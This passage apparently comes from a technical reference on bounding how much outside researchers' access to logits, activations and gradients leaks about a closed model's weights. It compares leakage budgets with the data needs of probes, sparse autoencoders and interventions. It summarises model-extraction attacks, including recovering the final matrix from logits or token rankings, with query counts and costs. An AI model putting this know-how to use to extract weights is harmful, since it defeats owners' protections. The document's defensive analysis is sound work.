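Once the total leakage is large enough to determine the weights, the only remaining protection is the difficulty of calculating them. This applies to the ellipsoid that contains a model's logits. For a model with the same dimensions as the example model, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* estimates that collecting the roughly 34 million outputs needed to determine the ellipsoid would cost about $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's API prices.

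Fitting the ellipsoid would then take thousands of years on 64 processors, though this is a rough extrapolation from tests in at most 256 dimensions and only gives a sense of scale. Memory would be another obstacle, because the best known method needs space proportional to the fourth power of the width. For a width of 8,192, that is about 36 petabytes at 8 bytes per number. This figure was calculated for this reference and ignores constant factors.

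Noisy parity shows the gap between information and computation more clearly. Suppose the secret is a string of 1,000 bits. Each sample lists a random set of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones there, but the odd-or-even answer is wrong one time in ten. A sample leaks at most 0.53 bits, so determining the secret reliably takes at least about 1,900 samples. By this reference's calculation, 2,500 would almost certainly be enough.

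Without the errors, anyone could find the secret from about 1,000 samples by elimination, the school method for solving linear equations. But elimination adds equations together, so the errors accumulate. A sum of ten equations is right only 55% of the time, and solving for 1,000 unknowns requires much longer sums. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible secrets is infeasible, and nobody knows an efficient method.

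This protection disappears if a language model generates the samples and the server also returns its logits, the kind of access that Golowich and colleagues rely on. The logits would give the correct report a probability of 90%, so the researcher could identify the right answer every time and use elimination again. The leakage per answer would rise from 0.53 bits to at most 1, while the task would go from apparently impossible to trivial.

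### How long hardness lasts

A limit that relies on hardness can fail without any change to the server. In 2026, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* showed that token rankings from enough prompts approximately reveal the final matrix. Before then, an owner might have thought it safe to hide token probabilities and show only the ranking. The method works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. It assumes that the final residual streams roughly follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true of real ones, but it still worked fairly well on Pythia 70M.

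Before that result, a limit based on published attacks would have counted a ranking as zero bits. A cap on response size would have counted it as almost as many bits as the logits, since a complete ranking of 128,256 tokens takes 1.99 million bits and the logits take 2.05 million (calculated for this reference).

The same paper proves that finding a matrix that can produce a given set of rankings is NP-hard, and probably harder. In its small test, ordinary training usually failed to fit a 128 × 64 matrix to more than 50 rankings. The proof is compatible with the attack because it concerns a matrix that fits the rankings exactly, while the attack produces an approximate one. An approximation would usually be enough for a thief, so the difficulty of exact recovery is a poor measure of the owner's risk. The proof also covers only the worst case, and nobody knows how hard the problem is for typical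 matrices.

Researchers can also overcome obstacles to an attack quickly. Ito and colleagues identified one and got around it in the same paper. AI systems now produce new cryptanalytic results too, so an owner can't assume that attacks on model weights will improve only as fast as a few specialists can work. Researchers have also studied these attacks much less than the problems behind standard encryption.

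But the protection only has to last while the model is worth stealing. The example model was old within three years of its release, and stealing it then would have gained a thief little. It seems reasonable for an owner to allow some extra access on the basis of hardness if a model will soon be obsolete, and to rely on response size if it must stay secret longer. The owner should also record every response, so that if a new attack appears, they can check whether recipients already have enough data to use it.

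### Keys too large to steal

Cryptographers have studied a similar budget in the bounded-retrieval model. In this model, malicious software has infected a computer and can run any calculation on the secret key, adapting each one to earlier results, but it can send out only a limited number of bits over the system's lifetime. Alwen and colleagues explain that the defence is to make the key much larger than this limit. Legitimate users read only a small part of the key each time, so the extra size takes up storage but barely slows them down.

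Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, calculate how well this protects a one-terabyte key. To encrypt a message, their scheme reads the key's bits at, say, 500 random positions and turns them into a short key for ordinary encryption. If an intruder has already sent out 100 gigabytes of information about the large key, the chance of guessing all 500 bits is about 1 in 2²⁷⁴.

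If the intruder copied a tenth of the key and guessed the rest, the chance would be about 1 in 2⁴³¹, as calculated for this reference. The intruder can do much better by sending out a well-chosen summary of the whole key. Bellare and colleagues' guarantee covers the best possible summary, so it doesn't depend on which attacks people have published.

The accounting used for big keys, including the lifetime limit and the allowance for adaptive questions, carries over to the example model's 141-gigabyte file, but the security does not, for several reasons.

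The bits of a big key are random and independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others, but trained weights are partly predictable, and a related open model may reveal much more about them. An intruder who knows 10% of a big key also still can't decrypt messages, while a thief with a rough approximation of a model's weights may have a working model.

Enlarging a model also adds far more computation than enlarging a key. Bellare and colleagues' scheme reads a few hundred bits per message, however large the key is. The example model uses nearly all of its 70.55 billion weights for every token, so doubling their number would roughly double the computation for each answer.

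Even for keys, we can't assume that safe limits add up. Suppose a scheme stays secure after ℓ bits of leakage, and somebody combines n independent copies of it. Alwen and colleagues warn that nobody can prove in general that the combination withstands nℓ bits, although it does for some particular schemes. An owner who found a safe limit for one layer of an 80-layer model therefore couldn't multiply it by 80 to get a limit for the whole model.

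The bounded-retrieval model also doesn't stop malicious software with access to a big key from using it to create a valid signature and sending that out, which takes very few bits. An AI model's answers are like those signatures, since somebody who collects enough of them can train a functional copy without learning the weights.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The chain rule and the bound from response size are theorems, so the remaining dispute is whether limits looser than response size are safe. Researchers could test such a limit on an open model with several published versions. They would treat one version as secret and give a team an earlier version and all the responses that the limit allows. A second team would get only the earlier version. Comparing the two teams' reconstructions would show how much the responses helped. To test whether personal limits fail in practice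 as well as in theory, researchers could divide the same responses among ten people who pool them only at the end.

If the first team built a usable copy of the secret version and the second could not, the budget would be too generous. If both teams failed, the evidence would be weaker, because a better method might succeed with the same data. Researchers could store the responses and repeat the test as methods and AI tools improve.

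A proof about typical trained weights would be stronger evidence for relying on hardness. It would have to show that recovering even a usable approximation from rounded responses is at least as hard as a problem cryptographers already trust to be hard. No such proof appears to exist for logits, activations or gradients.

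## Second dispute: does useful interpretability research fit a bit budget?

A limit based on response size would do little harm to research if experiments needed little data. Some experiments on the example model need only a few megabytes of responses, while others would export more than 50 times as much data as the weight file contains. Current frameworks for outside access don't distinguish between these experiments, because they sort requests by the kind of access and ignore the amount of data.

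### How access is limited today

Bucknall and Trager recommend giving each project the minimum access it needs and reserving more sensitive access for trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements. They describe that minimum as a list of permissions. Interpretability needed the most access of any field in their review, and one researcher told them "you'd need everything". Yet their core features for a research API include logits and fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) but not activations or gradients.

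The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to fill this gap. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, adopts these levels but defines them differently.

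| Level | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text answers, including written reasoning | Text answers |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning | Logits, written reasoning, fine-tuning, selected activations |
| AL3 | All logits, activations and gradients | All activations and gradients, and the weights themselves |

A researcher with AL3 access might therefore be sending internal-access queries or reading the weights directly, depending on whose definition the owner uses. None of the levels limits the number of bits or queries. Charnock and colleagues attach only one number to the levels, a recommended minimum of 20 business days for evaluators.

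They consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks. They worry most about white-box access, their term for the model access in AL3, because activations and gradients could help someone recover the model's parameters. They cite Milli and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues on this, but don't report how many queries the attacks took. They also suggest that an API lowers the risk because the parameters stay on the developer's servers. That prevents direct copying, but extraction attacks are designed to work through an API. According to the same paper, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026.

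Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to build an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each kind of access raises the risk of each kind of harm, as low, medium or high. For model theft, it rates queries that return text or logits as medium and reading a model's internals as high. But activations and weights share a row, and the reasons listed for the high rating are copying the weights and stealing the architecture, so an owner can't tell how risky activations are on their own. The matrix has no running total of the information extracted, though it gives a medium rating to long-term access that lets somebody extract information cumulatively. The suggested safeguards include limiting API access and reviewing query patterns, with no figures for either.

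### Probes

To find out whether a bit limit would be workable, we can estimate how much data common studies would take from the example model. We calculated all the volumes below for that model ourselves, at 16 bits per number.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the model's activations. For example, a researcher might collect the residual stream after one layer for many true and false statements, then fit a logistic regression to output values near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the layer contains information about truth that a weighted sum of its activations can extract.

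One residual-stream vector takes 131,072 bits, or about 16 kilobytes. Training a probe on a million of them would mean exporting 16.4 gigabytes, or 12% of the size of the weight file.

Published probes often use far fewer samples. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) studies Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same dimensions as the example model, and two smaller models. Its truthfulness datasets range from 371 to about 8,000 samples, and it cuts larger datasets on other topics to 4,000. Exporting one vector for each of 4,000 samples would produce 66 megabytes, or 0.05% of the file's size.

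The total rises quickly if the researcher wants more than one vector per sample. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes. Some learned from the final token of each statement, but another used every token of the response except the last five. A leakage budget of 1% of the file is 11.3 billion bits, enough for about 86,000 vectors. A set of 4,000 statements fits easily at one token each, but at 22 tokens each it needs 88,000 vectors and exceeds the budget.

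Searching for the best layer has a similar effect. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a reproduction of a known deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B used only the activations after layer 22, but for probes on several Chinese models, the researchers tried every layer. Trying every layer of the example model with 4,000 final tokens would export 5.2 gigabytes, or 3.7% of the file. A researcher could avoid most of this export by first choosing the layer on a related open model, if the two models are similar enough.

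### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs much more data. It learns a large dictionary of directions, often called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that single features correspond to recognisable concepts, even though single activations usually don't. It needs so much data because the dictionary may have over 100,000 entries, some of which are rarely active.

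The table shows how many activation vectors several published studies used, and how much data that many vectors would contain at the example model's width. The models in those studies were smaller and narrower than the example model.

| Study | Purpose | Activation vectors | Volume for the example model | Compared with the weight file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Testing released autoencoders | up to 150,000 | 2.5 GB | 1.7% |
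| *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* | Predicting autoencoders' errors | 247,000 | 4.0 GB | 2.9% |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | Training | 50 million | 819 GB | 5.8 times |
| *Your LLM, Your Style* | Training | 500 million | 8.2 TB | 58 times |
| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* | Training | 500 million | 8.2 TB | 58 times |
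| Lieberum and colleagues | Training | 4–16 billion | 66–262 TB | 460–1,900 times |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) only examined finished autoencoders, but even they would exceed a 1% budget. The training run in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) is fairly small compared with the others. Five hundred million seems to be a common choice. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) both used it, with models of 7 or 8 billion weights.

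*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) is at the top of the range. It describes more than 400 autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is about 1.13 million gigabytes). About 17 pebibytes would cover every layer of the two smaller models, which have 2.6 and 9 billion weights. That is roughly 800,000 times the combined size of their weight files at 16 bits per weight. Storing the activations at 16 bits per number instead of 32 would still leave a ratio of about 400,000.

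The successor project, *Gemma Scope 2*, was bigger. Google DeepMind's release announcement (2025) gives a total of about 110 petabytes of stored data, without a separate figure for activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in the accompanying technical paper that the release also includes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models. A transcoder learns to produce a feed-forward block's output from its input.

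Training a transcoder takes two vectors per token, while training an autoencoder takes one, so a cap on response size would count the transcoder's data as twice as risky. But the two vectors are a block's input and output, and the trained transcoder approximates what the block does. If any interpretability dataset helps someone steal the model, this one should, and a factor of two seems far too small to reflect the difference in risk.

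The required speed is also a problem. Lieberum and colleagues needed to read more than one gibibyte per second from disk to train a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-weight model without delays. A network link that fast could send the example model's entire weight file off-site in a little over two minutes.

### Interventions and attributions

Causal interventions need deep access but very little data. Suppose a researcher runs the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". During the second run, the server replaces the residual stream at one layer and position with the vector from the first run. If the logit for "Paris" then rises relative to that for "Rome", the vector carried information about the country. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the information travels.

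The researcher needs only one number from each intervention, the difference between the two logits. Such studies have no standard size, but one with 1,000 pairs of 20-token prompts would need 1.6 million interventions to try all 80 layers and 20 positions. The results would total 3.2 megabytes, or about 0.002% of the weight file. If the API could return only complete logit vectors, the same study would export 410 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of the weight file, and the researcher would discard almost all of it.

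Attribution methods estimate the same effects more cheaply. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend one called attribution patching for repeated testing during evaluations. It uses a gradient to approximate each intervention:

effect ≈ (a₁ − a₂) · g,

where a₁ and a₂ are the activation vectors from the two prompts and g is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to a₂. One backward pass gives g for every layer and position, so three passes through the model replace 1,600 interventions per pair.

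This makes the study easier to run but can greatly increase the amount of data exported. A researcher who wants to do the multiplication on their own computer needs three vectors for each of the 1.6 million combinations, or 79 gigabytes in total, which is 56% of the file. If the server does the multiplication and returns only the estimated effects, the total is again 3.2 megabytes. A simpler kind of attribution, which shows only which input tokens mattered, needs one input gradient per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, that is 0.3 gigabytes, or 0.2% of the file.

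A study of a single prompt can also depend on a lot of data collected earlier. McDougall and colleagues compare two ways of tracing a model's computation on one unfinished sentence. Both rely on transcoders, which first had to be trained for every layer.

### Three ceilings

An owner could compare these totals with the size of the weight file, the amount of information required for an extraction attack, or a 1% leakage budget.

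The published attack on the final matrix takes about 8,192 logit vectors. For activations, the only figure comes from counting one returned number per unknown weight, which gives about 104,000 token positions if queries return the residual stream after every layer. If queries return only the activations after layer 40, those depend on the embedding matrix and the first 40 layers, which hold about 35.3 billion weights. At 8,192 numbers per position, the count is about 4.3 million positions.

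For the 1% budget, the table counts every exported bit as leakage.

| Study of the example model | Share of the weight file | Smaller than the file? | Below the attack count? | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 4,000 vectors from one layer | 0.05% | yes | yes | yes |
| Probe, 4,000 tokens at all 80 layers | 3.7% | yes | yes | no |
| Probe, 1 million vectors from layer 40 | 12% | yes | yes | no |
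| Autoencoder, 500 million vectors from layer 40 | 58 times | no | no | no |
| Interventions, logit differences only | 0.002% | yes | yes | yes |
| Interventions, full logits | 2.9 times | no | no | no |
| Attribution, raw activations and gradients | 56% | yes | yes | no |
| Attribution, estimated effects only | 0.002% | yes | yes | yes |

An export smaller than the model's file is only weak evidence of safety. The million-vector probe exports 131 billion bits, and a usable copy of the example model would take only 81 billion if it compressed as well as the smaller model that Brown and colleagues tested. The attack counts are also weak evidence of danger, because nobody knows how to solve for 40 nonlinear layers at once, however many activations they have.

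All recipients share the budget in the 1% column. It would allow about 21 probes of 4,000 vectors each across all of them, after which nobody could export anything more.

Sorting studies by kind of access gives almost the opposite order. Tlaie and Farrell list sparse autoencoders among the techniques that need information about only one layer at a time. They list path patching, which uses interventions like the ones above to trace a behaviour through specific routes in the model, among those that need more comprehensive access. An owner who followed that order might approve the autoencoder and refuse the interventions, although the autoencoder would export about 2.6 million times as much data.

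### When only the result leaves

Researchers rarely need the activations for their own sake. A fitted probe for the example model has 8,192 weights and a constant, which take up about 131,000 bits, roughly the size of one activation vector. Training the probe on the owner's servers and exporting only the probe would cut the export from the million-vector study by a factor of about a million. A 1% budget would then cover about 86,000 probes. If the researcher needs only the probe's accuracy, 16 bits are enough.

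Bucknall and Trager note in their list of access types that training a probe may not require a researcher to see the activations. The size limit holds whatever labels the researcher chooses. Someone could fit a probe to only two examples and learn roughly the difference between their activation vectors, but that difference is no larger than the probe.

Autoencoders also benefit, but the result is larger. An autoencoder with 131,072 features, the number in *Your LLM, Your Style*, would have about 2.1 billion weights at the example model's width. Those weights would take up 34 billion bits, about 1/1,900 of the autoencoder's training data but still 3% of the model's weight file. An autoencoder with 16,384 features, the smallest size that Lieberum and colleagues trained, would take up 0.4% of the file and fit the budget.

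Once researchers have an autoencoder, they can request features instead of raw activations. If 64 features are active for each token, as in the same study, the server needs 17 bits to identify each feature and 16 bits to give its strength. The total is 2,112 bits per token, about a sixtieth of the size of the full vector.

Such rules would make research slower and harder to check. Lieberum and colleagues kept their activations on disk so they could retrain autoencoders whenever they wanted. They estimate that storing the data for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once. A researcher without the data has to go back to the owner for every change of method.

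Small choices can also matter, and outsiders may not know about them. The developers of Qwen Scope, a set of autoencoders for Alibaba's open models, filtered out unusually large activations but did not specify the threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tests three possible thresholds. Outsiders could not have done this with a closed model, even if they had the finished autoencoder, because the tests require running the underlying model.

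The researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed disagreed about how much work is possible without raw values. One thought it possible to map where a model stores information without knowing the actual numbers. Another warned that any such service would reveal the number and sizes of the model's components, which can be described in too few bits for a leakage budget to protect them.

### Two readings of the same totals

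An owner may conclude from these figures that exporting raw activations is indefensible. The data for one ordinary autoencoder are 58 times the size of the weight file. To fit a 1% budget, the information they reveal about the weights would have to be less than 1/5,800 of their size, and nobody has shown that it is. Recipients would also keep the data indefinitely, while attacks improve. If researchers can get most of the scientific value by exporting only a probe or a table of effects, the owner has little reason to accept the risk.

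Researchers can reply that response size clearly doesn't track the risk, since it counts one layer's activations as 58 times the size of the whole model. They can prove part of this. Activations after layer 40 depend on only 35.3 billion of the model's weights, which take up 565 billion bits, so 500 million activation vectors cannot leak more than 565 billion bits about the weights. Response size therefore overstates the leakage by a factor of at least 116.

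The proof helps them less than it appears to, because 565 billion bits is still half the weight file and 50 times the 1% budget. There is no comparable proof of overcounting for the million-vector probe. Its 8.2 billion numbers are fewer than the weights they depend on, so in principle every one could reveal something new.

The researcher wrote the prompt and already knows the text, so it also doesn't help to argue that activations mostly describe the text and not the model.

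Adding noise is a better way to keep the million-vector probe under the limit. In the earlier example, noise and an accurate predictor limited the leak to at most 0.79 bits per number. At that rate, the whole dataset would leak at most 6.5 billion bits, or 0.6% of the file. That much noise would probably do little harm to the accuracy of a probe fitted to a million examples. But a predictor that accurate may not exist for a model trained from scratch.

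### A measurement that would decide

The two sides disagree about how many bits per activation an informed outsider fails to predict, and about how that number changes as the outsider collects more data. Somebody could measure this on an open model.

A research team would treat the example model as secret and record its residual stream after layer 40 for a million tokens. This would take little compute, since a model of this size fits on one large graphics processor. The team would then build a predictor from everything an outsider might have, including the prompts, the architecture and other open models. It would reveal the activation vectors one at a time, recording how many bits the predictor needs to encode each one and then updating the predictor on that vector. The team should run this test twice, once giving the predictor the model's closest open relative and once giving it only unrelated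 models.

The running total limits the leakage just as the encoded lengths described earlier do. The million-vector probe would fit into a 1% budget only if the average were below 1.4 bits per number, compared with about 10.5 for an activation that nobody can predict. For the 500-million-vector autoencoder, the average would have to be below 0.003 bits per number.

A low average from the first few vectors onwards would support the researchers, because it would mean the outsider had little left to learn. An average that starts high and falls steeply would be more worrying, because a predictor that has learned to produce the activations after layer 40 from the prompt has learned to compute what the first 40 layers compute. The team could check this by replacing those layers with the predictor and testing whether the rest of the model still writes sensible text.

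An average that stays high would be ambiguous, because the predictor may be poor. So the team would also need to attack the model, using the same activations to reconstruct the weights or build a working substitute for the first 40 layers. It would then need to compare the result with what it could build from only public models and ordinary text answers. Owners would be right to refuse raw exports of that size if the activations made a large difference. If they made no difference despite serious attempts with the best available AI systems, the bits would still have left the server, but nobody would yet know how to use them.
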